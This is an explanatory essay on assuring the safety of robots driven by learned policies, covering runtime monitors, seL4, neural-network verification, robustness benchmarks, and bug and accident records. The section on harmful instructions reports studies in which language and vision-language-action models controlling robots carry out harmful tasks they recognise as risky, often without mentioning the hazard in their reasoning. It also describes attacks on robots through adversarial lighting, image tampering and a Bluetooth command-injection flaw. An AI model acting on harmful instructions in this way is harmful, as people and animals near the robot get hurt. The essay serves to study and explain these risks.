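For the knife, the builder could require the arm to keep the blade half a metre from everyone and to turn it away or retract it if someone approaches. This rule would need its own proof. The monitor also needs a signal that the gripper is holding a knife, and on a general-purpose robot that signal usually comes from the same kind of neural network that the monitor was meant to constrain.

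### Safe robots and useful robots

The best argument for this design is that the guarantee doesn't depend on the learned policy, which nobody knows how to verify. Engineers can retrain or replace the policy, and the proof about the monitor still holds. Testing can't offer this, because each new policy may fail in ways the old tests didn't cover. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends limiting a learned controller's authority instead of trying to verify it completely. The policy can take any action while the safety conditions hold, but it loses control of the robot if they are violated.

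The monitor is also small enough to verify. The warehouse robot's rule is one line of arithmetic, and a few people can examine its assumptions in an afternoon, which nobody can do with the weights of a neural network.

Critics can argue that safety is easy to guarantee for a robot that hardly does anything, and Mitsch and colleagues themselves note that a controller that never moves is trivially safe. Worst-case assumptions about acceleration, sensor error and braking together limit the warehouse robot to 0.2 m/s when a person appears to be 1 metre away. This is slower than the 0.25 m/s at which the example guarantee allows contact. Near people, the builder would do better with a robot that never exceeds 0.25 m/s and doesn't need to detect anyone.

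The formula leaves out other drawbacks. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues note in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) that safety filters can make a robot chatter, or switch rapidly between commands. A Simplex system lets its fast controller run only in states for which engineers have certified the safe one. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), most filters protect the vehicle without checking whether it can still complete its task. For example, a delivery robot could avoid every collision but run out of battery before it completes its delivery.

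Proofs can address part of this objection. Mitsch and colleagues and Bohrer and colleagues both proved liveness, which means that the robot can still reach its goal while following the safety rule. But these theorems depend on assumptions about how others around the robot behave. A person who keeps stepping into the robot's way can block it forever, and in a busy aisle several people may do so without meaning to.

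Engineers can also make the rules less strict. Jäger and colleagues give their robot several safe controllers and choose among them according to the situation, which restricts the fast controller less. In their path-tracking tests, the robot stayed safe when they injected faults and when the fast controller was a neural network trained by imitation. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier variant, Neural Simplex, in which the safe controller passes some information to the complex one to avoid unnecessary fallbacks. The paper's own version lets learned and verifiable perception software cooperate more closely.

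The objection is strongest in a kitchen or a hospital ward, where people are nearly always within a metre of the robot. It is much weaker in a warehouse with wide aisles, where the robot can drive fast most of the day and slow down for the occasional person.

The easiest way to gain speed is to assume that people will move less. If the monitor could rely on the person 1 metre away staying still, the limit would rise from 0.77 to about 1.8 m/s. But the monitor would then depend on software that can tell whether a person is about to take a step.

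## Learned perception and policies: what tests and proofs show

The warehouse robot uses one neural network to detect people in front of it and another to choose where its arm goes next. seL4's proofs don't show that either network's output is correct. If the person detector mistakes a kneeling worker for a pallet, seL4 delivers the report "clear" unaltered to the speed monitor, which then permits full speed towards the worker.

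### The missing specification

Klein, Heiser and their colleagues could prove seL4 correct because they could write down what "correct" means. They specified kernel calls in terms of threads, pages and capabilities, which exist inside the computer and have exact definitions.

Nobody can write a formula that defines whether an image shows a person. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and a specification of the detector would have to state the right answer for every combination of them. Engineers therefore train a network on labelled examples instead. The examples can't serve as the specification either, because they leave out nearly every image the robot will see.

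| Component | What "correct" means | Can anyone state it precisely enough to prove? |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Every behaviour is one the abstract specification allows | Yes |
| Speed monitor | No command exceeds the limit for the measured gap | Yes |
| Person detector | It reports a person whenever one is there | No, because nobody can define "person" in terms of pixels |
| Policy told to hand over a knife | The recipient gets the knife and nobody gets hurt | Only in part, for example speed, grip force and the direction of the blade |

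Whether a robot can safely hand over a knife also depends on who receives it. An engineer can require the arm to move slowly and point the blade away from the recipient, but a movement that is safe with a cook is dangerous with a toddler. The specification therefore has to define who may receive a knife, and the robot has to recognise them.

### Proving a property of a network

Researchers can still prove weaker statements about networks. These have the form

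for every input x in a region X, the output f(x) lies in a set Y.

For a detector, X might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most ε in each pixel, and Y the outputs in which "person" gets the highest score. This property is called local robustness. Testers can't try every image in X, because even a small region contains far too many.

Most of the networks in this field alternate weighted sums with a simple function, ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Take a tiny example with two such neurons. Its input x is the robot's offset from the middle of an aisle, between −1 and 1 metre, and its output y is a sideways correction speed in metres per second:

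h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂.

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Bound propagation pushes the whole range of inputs through the network at once. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because the calculation doesn't account for the fact that h₁ and h₂ can't both be large.

Branch-and-bound deals with this by splitting the problem into two cases. If x is at least 0, then h₂ is 0 and y is at most 1. If x is at most 0, then h₁ is 0 and y is at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so together they prove the property. If the engineer had tried to prove y ≤ 0.9 instead, the search would have found a counterexample at x = 1.

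Tighter bounds can make the split unnecessary. On this range, h₁ never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, and h₂ never rises above (1 − x)/2. The two lines add up to 1, so y is at most 1 for every x. The strongest current tools calculate such linear bounds on graphics processors and split only when the bounds are too loose.

Splitting can double the number of cases for each neuron whose input can be either positive or negative, so 300 such neurons can produce 2³⁰⁰ cases. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains that tools for large networks are therefore usually sound but incomplete, meaning that they should never report a false property as proved but may fail to prove a true one.

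### From aircraft advisories to the 2026 competition

The classic test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Researchers trained 45 small networks to replace its very large table of recommended turns. Each network has 300 neurons. It takes five inputs, which give the distance, directions and speeds of the two aircraft, and scores five possible advisories. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks. One is that "clear of conflict" must not be the preferred advisory when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

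Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) note in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each check, and the leading tools settled many in about two seconds.

ACAS Xu was suited to formal proof because its inputs include quantities such as angles, so a condition like "straight ahead" can be written as a range of input values. Ranges of pixel values can't express that condition, so the properties specified for vision networks nearly always concern small changes to one given image.

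The competition has grown quickly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted eight teams and 16 regular sets of problems. In 2026 there were 13 tools and 24 regular sets, with 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Its results on vision problems varied a great deal:

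| Networks | Property | Winner's result |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier with 138 million parameters | Changes to between one and all of the pixels don't alter the label | 18 of 18 proved |
| Classifiers of indoor objects, up to 7.4 million parameters | Tiny camera movements don't alter the label | 93 proved and 6 refuted, of 100 |
| Simplified object detector | At least one detection of the object survives small pixel changes | 66 of 72 proved |
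| Vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters | A change of 1/255 in each pixel doesn't alter the label | 123 of 200 proved |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | Small pixel changes don't alter the label | None proved and 36 refuted, of 45 |

The "tiny camera movements" are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre. Driving over a joint in the floor shakes a robot's camera far more than that. These properties also guarantee only that the detector's output stays the same, not that it is correct. If the detector misclassifies a kneeling worker as a pallet, a proof of local robustness shows that it will keep making that error when the light flickers.

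Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. The competition's organisers describe one classifier that labels 57% of ordinary test images correctly. For only 35% of the images is the label both correct and proven to stay the same under small pixel changes.

The largest network in the competition is the classifier with 138 million parameters, and robot policies are much larger. OpenVLA has 7 billion parameters, about 50 times as many, and π0 and π0.5 build on a model with 3 billion. Most of these policies are also transformers, which are harder to bound. The competition's vision transformers are roughly 40,000 times smaller than the model behind π0 and π0.5, and the winning tool still left 77 of the 200 problems unsolved. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. But the α,β-CROWN team, which supplied these problems, had removed most of the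 false properties, so a tool that wrongly answers "proved" may go undetected.

Work on language models has reached a similar scale. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checks whether GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, still predicts the same next word after very small changes to its input. The method certified 54% of samples with one safety factor, but that factor let some wrong certificates through. A larger factor was therefore necessary, and with it the method certified 40%. The choice of factor rests on tests rather than a theorem, so these certificates are weaker than a proof about seL4.

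Even a "proved" result in the competition gives less assurance than a proof about the kernel. Isabelle's small core checks every step of a seL4 proof, but most network verifiers only report an answer. The organisers counted 94 incorrect or unsupported results from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner. They would like to eventually require tools to produce checkable proofs. Language models may speed up this work, as they have for kernels. Two researchers had Claude write the runner-up, Vibecheck, over two months.

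### What researchers can certify about a robot policy

For whole policies, researchers have had to choose narrower targets. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) addresses someone tampering with a limited part of the camera image. The method covers different parts of the image in turn, so that at least one covered image hides the tampering completely. If the policy's actions agree closely enough across the covered images, the robot may act. The paper proves that in every certified run, the robot carries out only actions consistent with what the policy would have done without the tampering.

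This guarantee applies to a large policy and holds whatever the attacker puts in the image. But its standard is how the policy behaves without tampering, so the certificate is valid even if that behaviour is dangerous, such as handing a knife to a toddler.

*Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) bounds how far a camera-driven policy's actions can shift when the view changes. Bounds computed through the entire network were too loose to be useful, so the method applies them only to a small set of internal values. The resulting guarantee holds with a stated probability. A builder could use such a bound to decide how much room to leave around the arm.

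### Policies under changed conditions

For most questions about learned policies, tests are the only evidence. The usual benchmark is LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a bowl on a stove. The best open models complete 93% to 98% of them, according to *LIBERO-RIG* (2026).

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, took ten vision-language-action models (learned policies that take camera images and a written instruction) and changed one thing at a time. These are the success rates of four of them, in percent:

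| Change | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 97.1 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Lighting | 4.4 | 85.8 | 79.6 | 59.1 |
| Position of objects, or extra objects | 31.6 | 77.1 | 70.4 | 34.3 |
| Wording of the instruction | 26.8 | 81.5 | 61.0 | 71.8 |
| Camera position | 1.1 | 59.7 | 15.8 | 4.3 |
| Starting position of the arm | 4.1 | 37.2 | 6.6 | 50.3 |

Several models coped with extra objects but failed when the target object was somewhere new, which suggests that they had memorised where to reach. OpenVLA-OFT tolerated reworded instructions, apparently because it made little use of them. On one group of tasks, it did about as well with no instruction at all. When Fei and colleagues asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, its success rate fell almost to zero, and models often fetched the original object. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*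 (2026) points out that a reworded instruction usually calls for the same movement, so a policy can pass such a test by replaying what it learned.

Newer models do better on average but still have severe weaknesses. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), OpenPI, the public release of the π models, averaged 85% across six kinds of change. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 averaged 75%, but scored only 38% when the robot itself changed. *Retrieve to Act* (2026) reports that its success rate fell from 82% to 11% as the arm's starting position moved from 0.1 to 0.5 radians away from the usual one. The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lost under two percentage points when the lighting changed and none when the instructions were reworded, but it completed only 9.8% of tasks when the camera moved.

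Lighting chosen to make a robot fail reduces its performance much more than ordinary variation in lighting does. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026), it cut OpenVLA's success rate on one group of tasks from 84% to 1.6%. Software isolation does not prevent this, because an attacker can do it with a lamp, without access to the robot's software.

Small differences between these scores mean little. *Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints* (2026) measured the same copy of OpenVLA at 68%, 78% and 88% on the same tasks, depending on the simulator's version and how it placed the furniture, details the original papers left out. Simulation itself is less of a concern. In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) ran 28 tasks with 19 kinds of change, repeated some of the tests on real arms, and found that the simulated results tracked the real ones well.

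These benchmarks measure failed tasks, not injuries. They count the same failure whether an arm stops harmlessly short of the bowl or swings through the place where the bowl used to be and may hit somebody's hand. They do show how hard it is to say when a policy can be trusted. Lee and colleagues want developers to declare the conditions under which a policy's outputs are reliable, so that middleware can switch to a fallback when those conditions don't hold. They say the middleware would enforce this declaration without certifying it. For GR00T, an accurate declaration would have to include the arm's starting position to within a few tenths of a radian.

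### Harmful instructions

A policy can also perfectly perform a task it should refuse. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs tasks that need the same movement but differ in meaning, such as pushing an object into a harmless slot or into a power socket. The pairs distinguish refusal from inability, because a policy that can do the safe task can also do the dangerous one.

Researchers trained four models on safe tasks only. As the models got better at those, they also got better at dangerous tasks. On a real arm, with a soft mannequin in place of a child, π0 completed 46% of the safe tasks and 40% of the dangerous ones. For tasks that involved handing things to the mannequin, the figures were 89% and 82%.

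Chen and colleagues then added demonstrations in which the arm approaches and withdraws. The real arm went on to complete only 0.4% of dangerous tasks, with no loss on the safe ones. This is an impressive result for a simple change, but the evidence is limited. The arm made no dangerous handover to the mannequin in 100 trials, which is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, a household robot that got one such request a day could comply about once a month. In simulation, the remaining failures were mostly in pairs that look alike, including handovers to a baby, so the policy had probably learned what dangerous scenes look like more than why they are dangerous.

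They also tried a separate vision-language model as a judge that could block the policy. It caught 77% of dangerous cases on average and wrongly blocked 10% of safe ones. It missed every case of property damage.

General-purpose models contain much more information about danger than these policies do, and developers have begun to let them control robots directly. In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested twelve of them in 91 simulated household scenes where carrying out the instruction causes harm, for example closing a microwave door while a cat is in the way. The researchers also asked each model whether the instruction was risky.

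| Model | Called the instruction risky when asked | Refused when in control | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93% | 72% | 26% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88% | 72% | 24% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89% | 57% | 39% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 96% | 13% | 63% |
| Average of all twelve when in control | | 27% | 37% |

In about half of the harmful runs, the model's written reasoning never mentioned the victim or the hazard. Reminding the models that the people and animals were living beings lowered the average harm from 37% to 30%. Disguising the request made little difference because most of the danger came from the scene rather than the wording. In about a third of the scenes, the instruction alone showed no sign of danger, and the models caused harm half the time in those scenes.

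The scenes are simulated, and the simulator checks only for dangerous arrangements, such as a box resting on a lit burner. Chang and colleagues also gave every model a prompt that didn't mention safety, whereas a careful manufacturer would presumably include safety instructions. Even so, the gap between what the models recognised and what they did is too large to attribute to the simulator.

The eight vision-language-action models in the same study almost never held back from harmful tasks. They caused less harm only because they failed at most tasks, and π0.5's harm rate rose from 19% to 35% after further training on harmless tasks. A builder who sees a low harm rate should therefore first check whether the robot can complete tasks at all.

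The models caused harm most often when told to put closed medicine or cleaning products next to food or within reach of a baby or a kitten. They refused 7% of the time and caused harm in 61% of runs. In the example robot, such an action would pass every check described so far, because the policy sends its request through a permitted channel, the arm never exceeds v_set near a person, and any injury would come after the robot has left.

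### Proof against a model of the world

Some researchers want proofs to cover this kind of harm too. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that proof is the only reliable way to control AI systems more capable than people, because no system, however intelligent, can do what is mathematically impossible. In their proposal, AI would write the programs and the proofs, and people would need to trust only a small proof checker. Tegmark and Omohundro also hope to extract what a network has learned and turn it into ordinary code that can be verified.

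David Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), a group that includes both of them, set out a more general framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model. For a robot with policy π, the claim could be

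for every world M that the model allows, P(harm | π, M) ≤ ε.

The stopping-distance rule is a small example of this. In its world model, people walk at no more than 1.6 metres per second and the brakes achieve at least a certain deceleration. The model does not predict where anyone will go.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that proofs are about symbols, not the world, so someone has to show that the symbols match reality. For the harms people worry about most, such as those involving biology or human behaviour, he thinks the systems are far too complex to model. Even with a perfect model, he argues, nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough. He also doubts that AI will remove these obstacles in time to help with near-term threats.

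Nora Ammann, another of the framework's authors, answered Dickson and other critics in January 2025. Her reply stresses that the guarantees are relative to a model and were never meant to be absolute. This is a fair description of the framework, but it concedes that much of the safety argument lies outside the proof. Let δ be the probability that, in a given hour, reality falls outside the worlds that the model allows, because the brakes are worn, say, or somebody runs. Then

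P(harm) ≤ ε + δ.

If a verifier proves that ε is one in a billion, but δ is one in a thousand, the bound is about one in a thousand. A better proof would hardly change the bound, because only measurements or a more cautious model can reduce δ.

Later work supports Tegmark and Omohundro on the writing of proofs, since AI agents wrote the xv6 proof, which few people would have predicted in 2024. The same project supports Dickson on modelling, because tests exposed many mismatches in its hardware model, even though engineers design processors to behave predictably. Bohrer and colleagues' results also support Dickson, because their simulated car spent most of a fast drive outside the conditions its theorem assumes.

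A world model can, however, supply the specification that perception lacks. One set of problems in the 2026 competition joins two networks: the first generates a camera image of a car at a chosen distance, and the second estimates the distance from the image. Because the chosen distance is known, a tool can try to prove that the estimate is correct to within a given margin. Ladner and colleagues report that the winner proved 8 of the 21 properties and refuted 12. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) extends the idea to a whole control loop. A learned model replaces the camera, and the verifier follows sets of possible states step by step through the images, the controller and the resulting motion.

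These proofs cover only the images that the generator can produce, so they don't apply to a car at night in the rain if the generator never learned to draw one. The method suits a fixed camera in a well-lit aisle much better than one in a kitchen, where the model would also have to include what is in the bottles and what a child will do with them. For the kitchen, Dickson's objection seems right for now. If a robot only has to stop in time, a crude and pessimistic model of people is enough, as long as something detects them.

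Neither position is an argument against using a verified kernel. Tegmark and Omohundro would presumably make it one of the lowest layers in a stack of proofs that reaches from the hardware to the robot's behaviour. Dickson could accept the kernel's proof in full, because its specification describes the contents of a computer, where symbols are what matters. He would expect guarantees that strong to end at the motors. In the warehouse robot, δ includes the chance that Linux overwrites the monitor's speed limit, which seL4 greatly reduces. It also includes the chance that the detector misses a kneeling worker, which only tests can estimate at present.

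## What bug studies and accident records say about causes

How much a verified kernel reduces the risk to people depends on how often robots fail in ways a kernel can affect. Records of software vulnerabilities, bugs and accidents give a rough idea of how often they do.

### Critical vulnerabilities in Linux

The best evidence for a verified kernel comes from computer security. In *The Jury Is In*, Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018) examined all 115 Linux vulnerabilities rated critical by late 2017. For each one, they judged what an attacker could still do to a hypothetical bug-free application if Linux's services ran as separate programs on a microkernel. The application needed a network connection, file storage and a display. Two of the researchers scored each vulnerability independently, and the third settled any disagreements. They had too little information to classify three of the vulnerabilities.

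| Effect of changing the design | Vulnerabilities | Share of 112 |
|---|---|---|
| A microkernel eliminates the problem | 33 | 29% |
| A microkernel eliminates it only if the kernel is verified | 12 | 11% |
| The attacker can only shut down a service | 19 | 17% |
| The attacker can still read or change some of the application's data | 43 | 38% |
| No effect | 5 | 4% |

One vulnerability in the first row was in a driver for wireless USB devices. A crafted packet could make the driver copy far too much data and overwrite the kernel's memory. On a microkernel, the driver would have overwritten only its own memory. An example from the second row affected some Nexus phones, where Linux mishandled certain memory pages and let an application gain the kernel's privileges. Every kernel has to manage memory pages, so preventing this kind of bug requires a kernel that manages them correctly.

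The proof accounts for 12 eliminated vulnerabilities and the microkernel design for 33. This split understates the value of proof because the 33 cases assume that the microkernel has no exploitable bugs of its own, and commercial microkernels have had critical ones.

The results also look less favourable for a robot than for an office computer. In the paper's full list, all 62 vulnerabilities in the third and fourth rows still let the attacker shut down a service that the application uses. That usually means lost work on an office computer, but on the warehouse robot the service could be the camera. The robot would then stay safe only if the speed monitor slowed it down when reports stopped arriving.

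One of the five unaffected cases involves a touchscreen driver with access to a shared hardware bus. An attacker could use the bus to rewrite the phone's start-up software and take control before the kernel ran. A robot builder should check whether any driver on the robot has similar access.

Heiser helped create seL4, and the scorers knew which design they were assessing. The scores also involve judgement. One file-system vulnerability has a milder score in the paper's text than in its table. Biggs and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed a best case, in which developers write applications to trust the operating system as little as possible. They put the statistical uncertainty at about nine percentage points, which does not change the main result but makes the 11% figure for verification imprecise.

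Linux still has about 10 critical exploits a year, according to Heiser's reading of the public vulnerability list. That is a good reason to prevent Linux from accessing the motors on a networked robot, but it doesn't show what share of robot failures start in the kernel.

### Bugs in robot software

Several studies have classified bugs that developers fixed in open-source robot software. *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (Garcia, Feng and colleagues, 2020) covers 499 bugs in Apollo and Autoware, two driverless-car systems. *A Study on Software Bugs in Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Taylor, Boubin and colleagues) covers 277 bugs in the drone autopilots ArduPilot and PX4. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers 121 bugs from ten ROS projects, selected because they involved interactions between programs, with hardware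 or with the surroundings.

The table sorts their counts approximately by layer. It leaves out categories that don't fit, such as documentation and developers' tools.

| Layer | Driverless cars (499) | Drones (277) | ROS interactions (121) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | No category | No category | No category |
| Drivers and hardware access | 32 | 71 | 18 |
| Middleware and communication | 7 | 35 | 53 |
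| Planning and control | 139 | 95 | 4 |
| Perception and position estimates | 140 | 47 | 12 |
| Configuration | 136, also counted in other rows | Not counted separately | 30 |

A developer who finds a bug in Linux reports it to the Linux project, not to Autoware, so the empty kernel row doesn't mean that kernels never fail. The studies are more useful for showing how many things go wrong outside the kernel.

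In the driverless cars, 140 bugs directly affected driving, for example by causing the wrong speed or a bad turn, and 90 of them were in the planning software. Mistakes in handling memory or coordinating parallel tasks caused only two of the 140, but at least 11 of the 53 software crashes. The bug reports rarely make clear what a car would have done after its software crashed.

OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system, had a different mix of bugs. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes a study of 235 OpenPilot bugs, of which 31% involved the interface to particular car models and 26% involved planning and control. The interface share is probably high because the software has to work with many different cars.

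The drone study allows a rough estimate of what isolation could do, because Taylor and colleagues recorded which bugs made a drone crash or fly away:

| Cause | All bugs | Crash or fly-away |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong logic | 183 | 24 |
| Mishandled sensors | 63 | 23 |
| Memory errors | 13 | 11 |
| Parallel tasks | 3 | 1 |
| Other | 15 | 0 |

Memory errors were rare but very dangerous, causing 11 of the 59 crashes and fly-aways (about 19%). Isolation can stop such an error from spreading to other programs, but the drone may still fall if the error is in the flight controller itself. The 19% is therefore closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of the share that a verified kernel would have prevented. A few sensor bugs might be added to it. In five of the sensor bugs, faulty hardware interrupted the processor so often that other work stopped, and limiting the driver's processor time could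 contain some of those.

Isolation would not have helped with most of the other cases. In one, a drone's GPS failed and reported a speed of zero. The software treated this as a sign that the drone had stalled and crashed, so it switched off the motors in mid-air. In another, a command gave an altitude above sea level, but the navigation software treated it as height above the launch site. A verified kernel would have passed both values between programs correctly without detecting either error.

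*An Exploratory Study of Autopilot Software Bugs in Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) covered the same two autopilots, so its sample probably overlaps with the other study's. Wang, Li and colleagues judged 168 of 569 bugs to be specific to drones, and 17.3% of those involved support for particular hardware, mostly drivers. Some hardware bugs cannot be seen from the code alone. One pressure sensor gave bad readings because the program converted the pressure before the temperature. The two lines of code shared no variables, but the sensor's datasheet required the opposite order.

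Most of the ROS bugs arose in interactions between programs. In 23 of the 121 cases, developers had connected the programs wrongly, for example by giving a topic one name in the publisher and another in the subscriber. A system with a fixed list of channels, such as one built with seL4's Microkit, could expose some of these mistakes before the robot starts. This benefit comes from planning the connections in advance and doesn't require a verified kernel.

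Nine of the bugs involved collision detection. In one, the planner for a robot arm never received the shapes it needed to check for collisions, so the arm could hit obstacles. Chen and colleagues also mention a robot whose control module crashed when a user tried to cancel a task, and the robot kept moving even after it hit an obstacle. Isolation would have kept the other programs running, but the robot would have stopped only if one of them had detected the failure and cut the speed.

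A bug in one part of the code can also cause trouble in another. Timperley, van der Hoorn and colleagues recreated 221 bugs in ROS software. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, a 2026 paper on diagnosing faults in heavy vehicles, cites their finding that failures often involve several programs even when developers can fix them in a single file.

### Deaths and injuries at work

Accident records start from an injury, so using them doesn't require judging which bugs are dangerous. In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023), Larry Layne of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health identified 41 deaths from national records. Stationary robots were involved in 83% of them. In 78%, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, often during maintenance.

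*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) identified 77 robot accidents among the severe injuries that US employers reported from 2015 to 2022. The 54 involving stationary robots mostly caused finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso, while the 23 involving mobile robots mostly caused broken legs and feet.

Someone who enters a robot's enclosure to repair it can die because the robot carries out its normal program. A locked power switch or a gate that stops the robot when it opens protects against this, but a correct kernel does not. A correct kernel would also have made no difference with the driverless forklift in Washington State, which restarted as designed.

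But we can't tell from these records how many accidents began with a software fault. The descriptions are usually short, and an employer who reports that an arm "moved unexpectedly" may not know whether a person, a sensor or a program caused the movement. Most of the records also concern older industrial robots that repeat fixed movements and have much less software than the example robot.

### The Cruise collision

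Investigators looked much more closely at a collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A car with a human driver hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her too, then stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

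Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering company Exponent analysed the taxi's data. Their reports came out in January 2024. According to Exponent, the taxi's software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. It was programmed to pull over after a side collision, but a frontal collision with a person should have made it stay where it was. The woman's legs remained visible to one of the cameras, but the software did not identify or track her after the impact.

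| Layer | What happened |
|---|---|
| Perception | The software lost track of the woman and misjudged where the taxi had hit her |
| Planning | It chose to pull over, as its rules required for a side collision |
| Control | The taxi carried out the manoeuvre |
| Kernel and drivers | The investigation did not trace the dragging to a fault here |

The official recall fits this account and concerns the same part of the software. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles through the US road safety regulator because the collision detection software could make a vehicle pull over when it should stay still. The remedy was an update to that software. Exponent worked on Cruise's behalf, but its explanation wasn't favorable to the company.

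If the taxi had run on seL4, the kernel would have delivered the same wrong classification to the planner, and the taxi would still have pulled over, which was supposed to be the safe fallback. A separate monitor could have prevented the dragging if its rule had been to stay still after any collision until a person had checked the vehicle. However, a taxi that stops in a busy lane after every minor bump can cause another crash.

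California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because the authorities said the company had misrepresented the safety of its vehicles. Much of Quinn Emanuel's report concerns Cruise's failure to tell regulators clearly about the dragging, a failure that no part of the vehicle's software could have corrected.

### Break-ins to commercial robots

Isolation would have been more useful against a flaw that Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published in September 2025. It affected several four-legged and humanoid robots from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree. Owners connect these robots to Wi-Fi over Bluetooth, and the robots shared the same built-in encryption keys. An attacker within radio range could put a command in the field for the network name or password, and the robot would run it with full administrator rights. An infected robot could then infect others nearby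 without anyone's help. Public accounts describe possible attacks and report no injuries.

On seL4, the Wi-Fi setup program could be given access to only the radio and a place to store the password, not the motors, cameras or microphones. An attacker who took it over would get only that access. The shared keys would still be a serious mistake, and isolation would help much less if the builder put the setup program and the walking controller in the same Linux virtual machine.

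Isolation inside the robot would have done little about the DJI vacuum flaw, because the commands would have arrived from DJI's own servers through the normal channel. The servers needed to check who owned which vacuum.

### Why the records can't give one percentage

Fixed bugs aren't a representative sample of hazards. A bug count gives a wrong speed noticed in a simulator the same weight as a fault that could kill a pedestrian. Of the driverless-car bugs, 49 were mistakes in documentation, and the reports explicitly described only five as matters of safety or security. Incorrect configuration caused 102 bugs in Autoware but only 34 in Apollo. The difference may reflect how the two projects build and report their software as much as how well it drives.

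Bug reports can also omit some of the conditions that trigger a fault. Taylor and colleagues put five known sensor bugs back into the autopilots and tested them in simulation. They could trigger two of the bugs by disabling sensors that the original reports hadn't mentioned.

The studies of driverless cars, drones and ROS probably missed some kernel faults because of how they selected bugs. They all required an accepted fix, and the ROS study also excluded bugs that its researchers couldn't fully understand. A kernel fault may occur once, corrupt the planner's memory and not recur after a restart. If the planner crashes minutes after the fault, its developers would look for the cause in the planner. If the kernel itself crashes, it may not save the last log entries, which investigators need.

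Drone developers find it hard to locate faults even in their own code. Wang and colleagues could identify how developers had located the fault for only 35 of 65 drone-specific bugs in PX4. Developers had used flight logs for 21 of those 35. A low count of recorded kernel faults is therefore weaker evidence that such faults are rare than a low count of wrong turns would be, because anyone watching the vehicle can see a wrong turn.

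A further problem is that few robots with learned policies have worked around people for long. To show with 95% confidence that its robots cause fewer than one serious injury per million hours, a manufacturer would need about three million hours of operation without one. A thousand robots working 2,000 hours a year would take 18 months to reach that total, and if the manufacturer retrained the policy during that time, the earlier hours might not apply to the new policy.

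## How safety standards treat a verified kernel

A manufacturer has to argue that its robots will be safe enough before it sells the first one, because it can't run them around people for three million hours beforehand. Safety standards describe how to make that argument.

### From hazards to required reliability

The manufacturer starts by listing the hazards, or conditions that can lead to injury. The warehouse robot could drive into someone, pin someone against a shelf with its arm, or drop a crate. If redesigning the robot can't remove a hazard, the manufacturer adds a safety function, such as slowing down when a person is near. It then decides how reliable each function has to be and collects evidence that the function meets that target.

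ISO 13849, the usual standard for safety controls on machines, bases the required reliability on how serious the injury could be, how often people are exposed, and whether they can get out of the way. A collision with the warehouse robot could cause serious injury, and people are often nearby. The function that slows the robot therefore needs performance level d if people can usually step aside, or level e if they can't. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has a similar scale of safety integrity levels (SILs).

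| ISO 13849 | IEC 61508 | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Level c | SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Level d | SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| Level e | SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |

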